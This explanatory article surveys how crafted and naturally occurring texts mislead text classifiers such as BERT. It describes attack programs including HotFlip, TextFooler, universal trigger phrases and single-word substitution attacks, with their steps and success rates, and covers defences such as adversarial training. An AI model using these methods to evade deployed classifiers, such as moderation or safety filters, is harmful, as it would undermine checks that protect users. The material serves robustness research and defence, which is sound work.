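# How crafted and naturally occurring texts mislead text classifiers and language models

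## What counts as a misleading text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several categories. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", a review "favourable" or "unfavourable", or a forum post "abusive" or "acceptable". Companies use classifiers to filter mail and moderate comments, and social scientists use them to sort collections of documents too large for people to read in full.

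All of these programs make mistakes. Some mistakes happen on a crafted input, which is a text that somebody wrote or altered to make the model answer wrongly. A naturally occurring failure is a mistake on a text that people produced for some other purpose and nobody altered afterwards. Researchers often use the word "adversarial" for both, but inconsistently.

### From text to label

A modern classifier first splits the text into words or pieces of words. A trained neural network then turns the sequence into an embedding, or learned representation, which is a list of numbers (several hundred in a model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018). Texts that are similar in ways the network has learned to detect get similar embeddings, so researchers also use embeddings by themselves to compare documents. The classifier uses the embedding *h* to compute a score for each category *c*, typically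 *s_c = w_c · h + b_c*, where the weights *w_c* and the constant *b_c* come from training. It converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1 and outputs the category with the highest confidence. For example, scores of 2.0 for "unfavourable" and 0.5 for "favourable" become confidences of about 82% and 18%.

Changing one word changes *h*, and a small change in *h* can reverse the order of the two scores if they are close. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. A version of BERT trained on film reviews labelled it negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

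A classifier learns its weights from a training set of texts with known labels, and a separate test set measures how well it works. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) adds an ideal "true classifier" that is always correct, and has the human annotator stand in for it. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with the annotators' labels.

A general language model can do the same job without task-specific training. In the procedure that *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes, the user supplies an instruction with the text, the model answers in ordinary words, and a further step maps that answer to a category. A language model used this way is also a text classifier, but it can go wrong in more places, because the wording of the instruction and the mapping of the answer both affect the label.

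### A broad definition and a strict one

Let *x* be a text, *y* the label that people give it and *f(x)* the label that the model outputs. An adversarial input is a text that people can readily label but for which *f(x) ≠ y*. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) defines such inputs for images as the set {*x* ∈ *O* : *o(x) ≠ f(x)*}, where *O* contains the images that look realistic to people and *o*, the "oracle", is human judgement. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) widens *O* to anything with a recognisable class, realistic or not. The wider version seems to fit text better, because people can read spam full of digits and stray punctuation even though they don't normally write that way.

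The oracle is an idealisation. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) assumes that it is free of noise, and notes that for images it is often a group of human annotators. Annotators' judgements are noisy, especially when they concern tone or offensiveness.

The strict definition also requires a text *x′* that the model labelled correctly and a small change that turns *x′* into *x* without altering the correct label, so that *f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)*. A small change that should leave the correct label the same is called a perturbation. Every text that meets the strict definition also meets the broad one, but many texts meet only the broad one. For example, a sarcastic review that a model has always misclassified doesn't meet the strict definition because it has no correctly labelled original.

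Much of the appeal of the strict definition is practical. Human labelling is slow and expensive, as Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains, so researchers copy the label of a known image to its near neighbours. That is fairly safe when the change is a faint shift in pixel values. It is much less safe with text, where, as Morris and colleagues point out, two different sequences are never entirely indistinguishable. They propose that an altered text should satisfy some combination of four constraints, depending on the purpose:

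- the meaning stays the same;
- the grammar stays intact;
- the characters largely overlap with those of the original;
- a reader would not suspect tampering.

In one of their examples, an attack program broke the constraint on meaning by changing a film review's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which the program counted as a success, but most readers would say the new answer was reasonable. Preserving the meaning does not always preserve the correct label either. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

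Researchers also disagree about whether a definition should require intent. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term "adversarial examples", notes that it has no standard definition. He prefers to define them as inputs that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the mistake happens. He argues convincingly that if the definition required misclassification, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and would measure nothing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the same definition and stress that what matters is who supplied the input. This definition makes sense for security work, and the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025) likewise sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

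Defining misleading texts by intent is less useful to someone who wants to know why a classifier mislabels honest customers. A prankster and someone sincere can write the same sentence, and the model receives the same input either way. It seems cleaner to ask separately whether the model fails on a text that people get right, and where the text came from. Goodfellow's point about error rates still applies to the broad definition. If adversarial inputs are by definition the ones a model got wrong, its accuracy on them is always zero. Studies can instead report how often an attack succeeds, or how a model does on texts that fooled another model.

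### Four origins

An algorithm can produce a misleading text by starting from one that the classifier labels correctly and trying synonyms, misspellings, insertions or paraphrases until the label changes.

People write some misleading texts to test a model. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes a common arrangement in which a crowd worker interacts with a model in real time and has an incentive to find examples on which it fails. Other testers write without interacting with a model and target a suspected weakness, such as difficulty with negation.

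Adversarial filtering selects existing texts that models fail on. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) distinguishes it from collecting new examples from annotators. According to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), the candidate texts often come from crowdsourcing, so they may be unaltered but still have been written only for the data set.

Some misleading inputs occur in ordinary use, without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs that the wind has knocked over and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them, both of which a self-driving car must handle. A similar case in text might be a patient's post about a "positive" biopsy, which a sentiment classifier mistakes for good news.

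Crafted texts are those that a program alters or that people write to test a model. Filtering existing texts or using a model in the ordinary way can uncover naturally occurring failures, provided that the texts were written for some other purpose. A text's origin also determines what a failure rate can mean. The rate for altered texts depends on how extensively the program searched and how closely it preserved the original meaning, while the rate for texts that people write against a model depends on the writers' skill and patience. Only a sample drawn from ordinary use, without regard to the model's answers, can show how often the model fails in that use.

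### Natural-looking and naturally occurring

Many papers with "natural" in the title are about crafted inputs. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) uses the word for program-generated sentences and images that resemble what a person might produce. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the "natural triggers" are attack phrases that read more like English than earlier ones did, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) uses the word in the same way. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) count a text as natural if human judges find it coherent, well-formed and likely to be the work of a human. In their hate-speech experiment, 73% of the texts produced by one version of their generator passed as natural.

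Whether a text occurred naturally depends on how it came to be written, not on how natural its wording looks. Real posts are often fragmentary and misspelt, and a judge might well reject some of them as unlikely to come from a person.

*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) uses the naturally occurring sense, defining natural adversarial examples as {*x* ∈ *S* : *O(x) ≠ F(x)*}. This is the broad definition again, except that *S* contains only images that occur naturally and look realistic to people. Taken literally, it covers every mistake a classifier makes on a real photograph. The work that made the phrase popular used it much more narrowly.

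### Photographs chosen because a model failed

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, a paper on image recognition, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) were concerned that the test set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, was easy because models could succeed by using background cues such as the green pasture behind a cow. They therefore built a harder set, ImageNet-A, from unmodified photographs that users had uploaded to sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.

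For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs with that tag. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if any crop led to the correct answer or if either version gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, so that one type of mistake would not dominate the set, which left 1,452. From these, graduate students picked 80 that were clear and showed a single class. The finished set has 7,500 images across 200 classes.

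DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard photographs of the same classes, and the team estimated that its own graduate students were about 90% accurate on ImageNet-A. So people could recognise the photographs, and different models failed on the same ones. The same paper reports a higher score, 28.2%, for a newer type of network. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) still uses both the phrase and the data set, now to test models that combine images with language.

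None of these figures measures how common such failures are. The share of 8,925 out of 81,413, about 11%, is not a failure rate, because the filter lowered it by discarding every photograph with even one successful crop, while wrong user tags and photographs of several objects raised it. The final 80 are about 0.1% of the dragonflies, but that number depended on how many hours the students put in, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that they could have picked hundreds more with more time.

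A classifier that labels 10,000 reviews with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors. On a new test set containing only those 500 reviews, the same classifier would score 0%. Bowman argues that one can construct such a test set for any model that makes errors. He extends the argument to people, since annotators disagree on many examples as a matter of judgement. Even a careful annotator will sometimes depart from the majority, and would score 0% on a test set of only those cases.

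A test set built from one classifier's errors also distorts comparisons between models. If a second classifier also makes 500 errors, but on different reviews, it scores 100% on this set and looks far better than the first, though the two are equally accurate. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* criticizes adversarial filtering because it rewards developers for models that are different without being better. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this concern by using 18 models as filters. Stronger filters produced harder test sets, but the choice of filter could change how the other models ranked. The method also selected a disproportionate number of examples on which annotators disagreed.

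Selecting texts that a classifier gets wrong also concentrates label errors, which are wrong "correct answers" in a data set. If 100 of the 10,000 reviews carry the wrong label, a classifier that reads those 100 correctly is counted as wrong on each. Label errors then make up 1% of the reviews but 20% of the apparent failures. Anyone who collects failures without having people reread them will therefore also collect many annotator errors.

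### When an error is more than an error

*MagNet* (2017), a paper on defending classifiers, reserves the word "adversarial" for inputs that an attacker generates artificially. It treats natural mistakes as testing errors, a sign that the classifier generalises poorly. This distinction is reasonable, because every imperfect classifier gets some real texts wrong, and calling those mistakes adversarial does not explain them. To deserve separate study, naturally occurring failures must have some feature beyond being errors.

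One possible criterion for a misleading text is that people find the right answer obvious. This rules out label errors and matters of taste, but only if several people have read the text and agreed on the answer.

Another possible criterion is the classifier's confidence in its mistake. Confident mistakes do more harm in practice because operators often send only low-confidence cases to a human. ImageNet-A's selection rule doesn't ensure that mistakes are confident. It required confidence in the correct class to be below 15%, but with 200 classes the rest may be spread thinly over many wrong ones. With only two labels, the same rule would leave over 85% for the wrong one.

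Different models may also fail on the same texts. If two classifiers with 95% accuracy made their errors independently, both would fail on only about 25 of the 10,000 reviews (5% of 5%). A much larger overlap means that some texts are hard for both, so replacing one model with the other or letting several vote won't help much. Hendrycks and colleagues found that different models often failed on the same images, but noted that filtered text examples had not transferred reliably from one model to another. This comparison is loose, because text researchers had mostly removed the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A kept only the hardest.

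Errors can be systematic, and this feature has the widest consequences. Suppose that 400 of the 500 errors fall among 1,000 reviews of one kind, such as favourable reviews of horror films. If the errors were spread evenly, those 1,000 reviews would contain about 50. Accuracy is 60% on those reviews and 98.9% on the other 9,000, so the overall accuracy of 95% applies to neither group. A classifier's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 60%.

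The groups have to be defined without using the classifier's errors, because a small group can show low accuracy by chance. A classifier that is 95% accurate on every kind of review will make three or more errors in about 7.5% of groups of 20. Someone who inspects a hundred such groups should therefore expect seven or eight with measured accuracy of 85% or less.

A pattern like the one in the horror reviews could arise if the classifier learned from reviews of household appliances, where "terrifying" and "sick" nearly always accompany complaints. A link that holds in the training data but is no reason for the label is a spurious correlation. This one does little damage as long as people use the classifier only on appliance reviews. Using it on film reviews creates a distribution shift, a difference between the texts a model learned from and the texts people use it on, and the link no longer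 holds.

Most of the errors also mark favourable reviews as unfavourable, which accuracy does not show. A false positive rate is the share of texts without a property that a classifier marks as having it. Here, it is the share of favourable reviews marked as unfavourable. If half of the 10,000 reviews are favourable and the remaining 100 errors are split evenly between favourable and unfavourable reviews, the false positive rate is 9% overall, 40% for favourable horror reviews and 1.25% for all other favourable reviews.

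Now suppose a film scholar uses the classifier's output as data. A category that a classifier or language model assigns and a study uses as data is a machine-made label. If the collection contains 2,000 reviews of horror films, half of them favourable, the classifier will label about 30% of them favourable, compared with about 50% of the other reviews. The scholar would report that audiences like horror less, but the whole difference would come from the classifier. Genre is a confounder in this study, meaning an attribute that influences a measurement meant to capture something else, in this case the audience's opinion. Raising the number of reviews from 10,000 to a million would make the false finding look more certain without shrinking the gap.

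## Experiments with altered texts

Researchers often alter texts to mislead classifiers that judge the sentiment of reviews or sort news reports by topic, such as world, sports, business and technology. They also attack entailment classifiers, which decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled texts whose label an attack program changes. If accuracy falls from 86% to 11.5%, for example, the success rate is (86 − 11.5)/86, or about 87%. A "white-box" program can use the classifier's weights, whereas a "black-box" program can only submit texts and read the resulting labels and confidences.

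### HotFlip

Replacing each word of a 20-word review with every word in a 30,000-word vocabulary gives 600,000 altered texts, and running the classifier on all of them to find one good swap is slow. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of these runs by estimating the effect of each swap.

The estimate starts from the loss *J*, which is usually minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so a high loss means low confidence. Each token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) enters the network as its own embedding. The gradient *g_i* gives the rate at which *J* changes as the embedding at position *i* moves in any direction. Swapping token *a* for token *b* moves that embedding from *e_a* to *e_b*, so the loss changes by approximately

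(*e_b* − *e_a*) · *g_i*.

One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the gradients for all positions. Estimating the effect of each possible swap then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. Suppose the original embedding is *e_a* = (1, 2), the replacement is *e_b* = (2, 1), and the gradient is *g_i* = (0.5, −1). The estimated increase in loss is 1.5. If the classifier had 80% confidence in the correct label, an increase of that size would raise its loss from 0.22 to 1.72 and lower its confidence to about 18%.

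The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a swap is a large one. To combine several swaps, the program therefore keeps a few of the most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradients for each, and makes one more swap in each.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that processes text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report on the South African township of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence). Their attack program could change up to 10% of a text's characters, and it succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. Human readers labeled the altered texts almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% compared with 87.5%. Random typos are much less effective than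 the changes the program chooses.

The same method rarely worked on whole words. The target was a film-review classifier, and each replacement had to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech. The program also did not replace function words such as "the". Under these rules it found only 41 successful alterations with one or two swaps, which is 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One of them replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sentence calling *Enigma* a good name for such an obtuse film. The complaint is the same in both versions, so the classifier made a real mistake.

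### TextFooler

Two years later, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported far higher success with word swaps, and without access to the classifier's weights. Their program, TextFooler, works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion alone changes the label, it adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It ranks the words by this score and skips function words.
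2. For the highest-ranked word, it looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together.
3. It drops candidates with a different part of speech. It also drops those that make the whole text too dissimilar to the original, according to a separate program that turns sentences into embeddings.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word.

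The search is greedy, so it never undoes a swap. "Similar" in steps 2 and 3 refers to cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The minimum similarity for a replacement word mattered a great deal. Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7, but two later studies of the same program give 0.5.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several collections. They claim in their introduction that accuracy fell below 10% for almost all target models, with under 20% of the words changed. This is true of the entailment classifiers and most of the older networks, but BERT's accuracy fell below 10% on only one of the five classification collections, the business reviews from Yelp (97.0% to 6.6%). It fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on single sentences from film reviews, from 90.9% to 13.6% on full film reviews, and from 94.2% to 12.5%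 on news topics, where the program changed 22% of the words.

The attack was much less effective without the word ranking. When the program changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the film-review sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

In one successful alteration, the program changed a review that described its characters as "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and an older network then labelled the review positive. If all the altered texts kept their meaning as well as this one, the results would show a serious weakness in the classifiers.

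### Whether the altered texts keep their label

A changed answer is a mistake only if the correct label stayed the same. Jin and colleagues checked whether it did for 100 film-review sentences. Judges gave the altered sentence the same label as the original in 92% of cases and rated the similarity of the two sentences at 0.91 out of 1.

Morris and colleagues objected that such studies asked about similarity, since people may call two long texts similar merely because they differ in only a few words. They instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28. In half of the cases, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Judges who saw a mix of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

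The team then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. Replacement words now needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the originals, whole texts needed at least 0.98, and the changes could not add any errors that the grammar checker detected. The success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. On film-review sentences it fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and removing only the word-similarity rule raised it to 52.9%. Most of the original success therefore depended on allowing replacements that were not close synonyms.

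Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve the meaning. They showed crowd workers 100 substitutions from each of four attack programs, with a few words of context. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived, and the other three programs had lower shares. The researchers counted an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If 24% of single substitutions are valid, about 6% of texts with two substitutions would be, and about 1% of texts with three.

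This calculation is harsh, because one poor word disqualifies the whole text. It also treats substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge, but they think this makes their estimate too generous to the attacks. More importantly, it measures whether the meaning has changed, while a classifier's mistake depends on whether the correct label has. For example, replacing "dull" with "slow" changes what a review says without making it favourable.

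Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found the usual automatic checks on meaning and grammar "highly insufficient" for catching invalid substitutions. One cause of such substitutions is that programs take synonyms from a thesaurus without checking which sense of the word the sentence uses. Jin and colleagues had already noticed a case in their own results, where "shows" became "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another. But Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude many substitutions that people accept. The 5% to 15% that Morris and colleagues found therefore probably underestimates how often some acceptable swap would work.

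Swapping single words may be a bad way to alter a text. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by having people make the swaps. Their 43 crowd workers could replace individual words in full film reviews but could not add or delete any, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each attempt, they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with 93.8% accuracy.

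The workers changed the classifier's label on 48.8% of 170 reviews, and TextFooler did so on 99.4%. Separate raters judged that the original sentiment survived in 58% of the workers' successful alterations and 93% of TextFooler's. The workers were more efficient, needing about 11 attempts per success where TextFooler needed over 500. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since people can't be asked to try thousands of variants, but it doesn't support the idea that careful humans would produce much better substitutions.

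One of the reviews suggests how TextFooler's 93% can be consistent with the finding that it seldom preserves meaning. The reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" ever, and TextFooler changed the word to "neatest". That reversed the meaning of the phrase, but the raters still scored the sentiment of the whole review 1 out of 5, the lowest possible. A full-length review has plenty of other sentences that show the writer hated the film.

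A single sentence offers less of this protection. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024), people checked film-review sentences altered by TextFooler and judged that only 69% kept their label. The table compares the judgements.

| Study | Texts | What judges assessed | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | film-review sentences | label of each text | 92% same label |
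| Xu and colleagues | film-review sentences | whether the label survives | 69% |
| Xu and colleagues | news reports | whether the label survives | 80% |
| Mozes and colleagues | full film reviews | sentiment of each text | 93% same sentiment |
| Morris and colleagues | film and business reviews | whether the meaning survives | average 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | single substitutions in context | whether the meaning survives | 24% above 5 out of 7 |

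The first two rows give different results for the same kind of text. The studies attacked different classifiers and asked the question differently, but neither difference seems enough to explain a gap of 23 points. Noise in people's judgements probably explains some of the lost labels. In *Double Perturbation*, a 2021 study, people gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of ordinary texts and 71% of texts constructed so that the swap would mislead the classifier. Apparently even an ordinary synonym changes some people's judgements, or their judgements were inconsistent to begin with.

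TextFooler still often misleads BERT even if we exclude altered sentences that no longer fit their original label. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, it changed BERT's label on 72% of the film-review sentences. If 69% of those kept their correct label, BERT was wrong on about half of all the sentences attacked. Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust if only close synonyms count, but it is not robust if attacks may make any change that wouldn't alter the label readers give.

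### Attacks closer to ordinary language

Some attacks put a phrase in front of the unchanged original text. The attacker looks for a single phrase, called a "trigger", that misleads the classifier on as many texts as possible. Earlier triggers were strings of unrelated words. To find more natural ones, Song and colleagues used a network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and adjusted the numbers step by step to raise the classifier's loss. They kept the numbers close to their starting values because numbers further away tend to produce gibberish. After 256 searches, they picked the phrase that best balanced misleading the classifier with fluency.

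One resulting trigger was "combined energy efficiency". Placing it in front of negative film reviews reduced the share that the classifier, an older type of network, labelled correctly from 82.57% to 19.96%. The team had barred words that express sentiment, so the phrase does not make a negative review positive, and the objection that altered texts lose their original labels has little force here. A reader would instead object that the phrase has nothing to do with the film. Raters judged 44% of texts with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of those with the older kind and 83% of real texts.

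Longer triggers lowered accuracy more but read less naturally. An eight-word trigger, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", cut accuracy on negative reviews to 8.55%. Triggers found on the older network also worked on BERT, probably because both classifiers had learned the same spurious correlation from the same training reviews. BERT's accuracy dropped by about 51% on negative reviews and 14% on positive ones.

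NaturalAdversaries, the program by Gabriel and colleagues, writes new texts instead of altering existing ones. It finds the words that most influence the target classifier and passes them, with a wrong label, to a small language model trained to imitate the classifier. The model then writes a text around those words. People have to supply the correct label for each new text because there is no original to copy it from.

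On entailment, judges found 89% of its texts natural, compared with 57% for TextFooler. Its success rate against the target classifier was lower, at 27% compared with TextFooler's 57%. Against a second classifier, which neither program had used in its search, the rates were 42% and 46%. With 150 texts per method, that four-point gap could easily be chance. TextFooler's advantage therefore seems to come largely from fitting its changes to one particular classifier. Someone looking for weaknesses that several classifiers share would lose little by using the more natural texts.

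Rewriting a whole sentence can also mislead a classifier. In an example from VentureBeat's *Researchers develop sentence rewriting technique to fool text classifiers*, a news classifier labelled "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" as "World" but "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership" as "Business". This example is more troubling than most word swaps because an editor could have chosen either headline. Such rewrites are harder to produce in bulk, though, because a program must check that each one keeps the original meaning.

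### The power of single words

Xu and colleagues noticed that many successful attacks change just one word. Such attacks made up 17% to 39% of the successes on news reports and 49% to 67% on film-review sentences, depending on the attack program. The same words also kept turning up. For instance, inserting "online" repeatedly caused business news to be misclassified as technology.

They therefore gave each word *w* a score κ(*w*), the share of correctly labelled sentences whose label changes when *w* replaces some word in the sentence. A classifier's robustness ρ is 1 minus the average of κ over the vocabulary. Computing these scores exactly for BERT meant trying every word at every position, which took 197 hours of processor time for news and 115 for film reviews. The average word could change the label of about 9% of the news sentences and 16% of the film-review sentences. The highest-scoring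 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 30 of 30,000 words, could change the label of as many as 38.7% of the news sentences and 49.4% of the film-review sentences.

These scores do not account for meaning or fluency. If replacing "good" with "awful" in a favourable review changes the classifier's answer, the new answer is correct, but κ still counts the change.

According to MIT's own account of the study, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary "could account for almost half of all these reversals" in some applications. This claim is stronger than the study's finding and does not fit its scores. If the average word changes the label of 16% of the film-review sentences, then 30,000 words produce the equivalent of about 4,900 reversals of the whole collection. One-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary is 30 words, which could contribute at most 30 of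 those reversals, or 0.6%, even if each word changed the label of every sentence. The study supports the more modest claim that a few words can each change the label of a large share of sentences. Thousands of other words can also change labels, though less often.

Xu and colleagues used these scores to build an attack. It tries each of the 50 most powerful words at every position in a sentence, collects the versions that change the classifier's label, and chooses the one that scores best on fluency and similarity to the original. By replacing a single word, the attack changed BERT's label on 82.7% of the news reports and 93.5% of the film-review sentences. Human checkers found that the correct label still applied to 87% of the altered news reports and 93% of the altered film-review sentences, both higher than TextFooler's rates on the same collections.

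Morris and colleagues found few altered texts that fooled the classifier because they allowed only close synonyms. Xu and colleagues allowed any word, provided that the sentence as a whole stayed similar, and found many that fooled the classifier but that people still labelled as before. A classifier that is rarely fooled by synonyms can apparently still be fooled often by words that ought to be irrelevant. The checkers rated the fluency of Xu and colleagues' sentences at only about 3.4 or 3.5 out of 5, so many of them would seem slightly off to a reader. Computing κ also requires access to the classifier's weights, although someone with that access could pass the list of words on to others.

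### Retraining and larger models

Developers can defend against these attacks with adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training set. HotFlip is fast enough to generate such texts throughout training. For the character-based news classifier, this reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered texts. Training with random character changes instead left the success rate at 96%, so the gain came from using changes chosen to mislead the classifier.

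Studies disagree on whether retraining a model on texts with swapped words makes it more robust to such swaps. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on texts altered by TextFooler, its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on entailment, so it still got more than four in five wrong on both tasks. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on film-review sentences, averaged the results over five training runs and found no significant change in robustness.

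Hauser and colleagues got much better results with a method that needs less computation. During training, they replaced influential words with loosely related ones, without running a full attack. This lowered TextFooler's success rate from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews, though it was still 52% on news. They then had the classifier label eight randomly altered copies of each incoming text and combined the scores. This cut the success rate to about 4% on both collections and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by less than one percentage point.

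That last figure is probably too optimistic. The defence drew its replacement words with the same similarity threshold as the attack, so it was in effect matched to the attack in advance. Hauser and colleagues also describe the combined vote as reversing attacks that had already succeeded, which suggests that the attack program, unlike a determined attacker, did not search for texts that would survive the vote.

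Xu and colleagues' retraining method, which targets single-word changes, gave uneven results. It reduced their own attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7% on news, but only from 93.5% to 61.8% on film-review sentences. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it made almost no difference on film-review sentences (73.2% before and 73.4% after). After retraining, BERT's robustness score ρ was 99.8% on film-review sentences from the training set and 83.1% on new ones, so much of the protection covered only sentences it had already seen, which may explain the weaker results.

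Gabriel and colleagues trained an entailment classifier further on 150 natural-looking texts from NaturalAdversaries, but its score on a separate set of difficult examples did not improve either, staying at 77%.

There is less evidence on whether larger models are harder to attack. Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate models generally were, and BERT resisted attack better than the older networks, but it differs from them in design and training as well as size. BERT and DistilBERT are a closer comparison, and Xu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for BERT, the larger of the two. Before retraining, their attack succeeded more often against DistilBERT on news but more often against BERT on film-review sentences. Comparisons across studies are even less reliable. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on full film reviews works out at 85% in the original experiment, whereas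 Mozes and colleagues cite a later implementation that reached 100% on 100 reviews.

The BERT and RoBERTa models in these experiments have roughly 110 to 125 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and developers trained each model for a single task. Large language models in use in 2026 are far bigger and can label texts without such training, so the results for BERT, including those on retraining, are a poor guide to how these larger models would perform. Companies still use classifiers, according to MIT, to check a chatbot's answers before customers see them. A bank, for instance, can use one to catch anything that sounds like financial advice.

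A large language model can do well on the texts that misled BERT simply because the program tailored them to BERT. Jin and colleagues tried their altered film reviews on classifiers other than the one under attack, and those classifiers still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. On entailment, they labelled between 49% and 68% correctly. A fair test would run a new search for misleading changes against the large model itself, then have people relabel every text that changed its answer.

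## Tests with hand-written sentences

An attack program such as TextFooler keeps any change that fools the classifier, and people then have to check whether the original label is still correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing plain, grammatical sentences themselves to test for a suspected weakness. Often they write a template, a sentence with slots for names, nouns or verbs, and a program fills the slots in thousands of ways. The researchers know the right answers in advance and give every model the same sentences. They can also write two sentences that differ by one word to narrow down the cause of a failure.

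Failure rates on hand-written sentences, like those on other crafted texts, don't measure how often a classifier goes wrong in ordinary use, where such sentences may be rare. The tests also miss weaknesses that nobody suspected.

### Word overlap in entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that entailment classifiers used a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all of its words. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

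Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. Every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of the pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a classifier could not reject a sentence like "The book read the student" because it is absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI, the standard collection of about 393,000 pairs on which they trained the classifiers.

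BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, depending on the type of overlap, it correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but only 4% to 16% of those in which it does not. It mislabelled every pair in which the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

Only 261 of MNLI's training pairs, about one in 1,500, contradict the shortcut, while 2,158 support it, so training did little to discourage it. If the test set has a similar share of contradicting pairs, a classifier that gets all of them wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The standard test could therefore hardly have detected the nearly total failure that HANS exposes.

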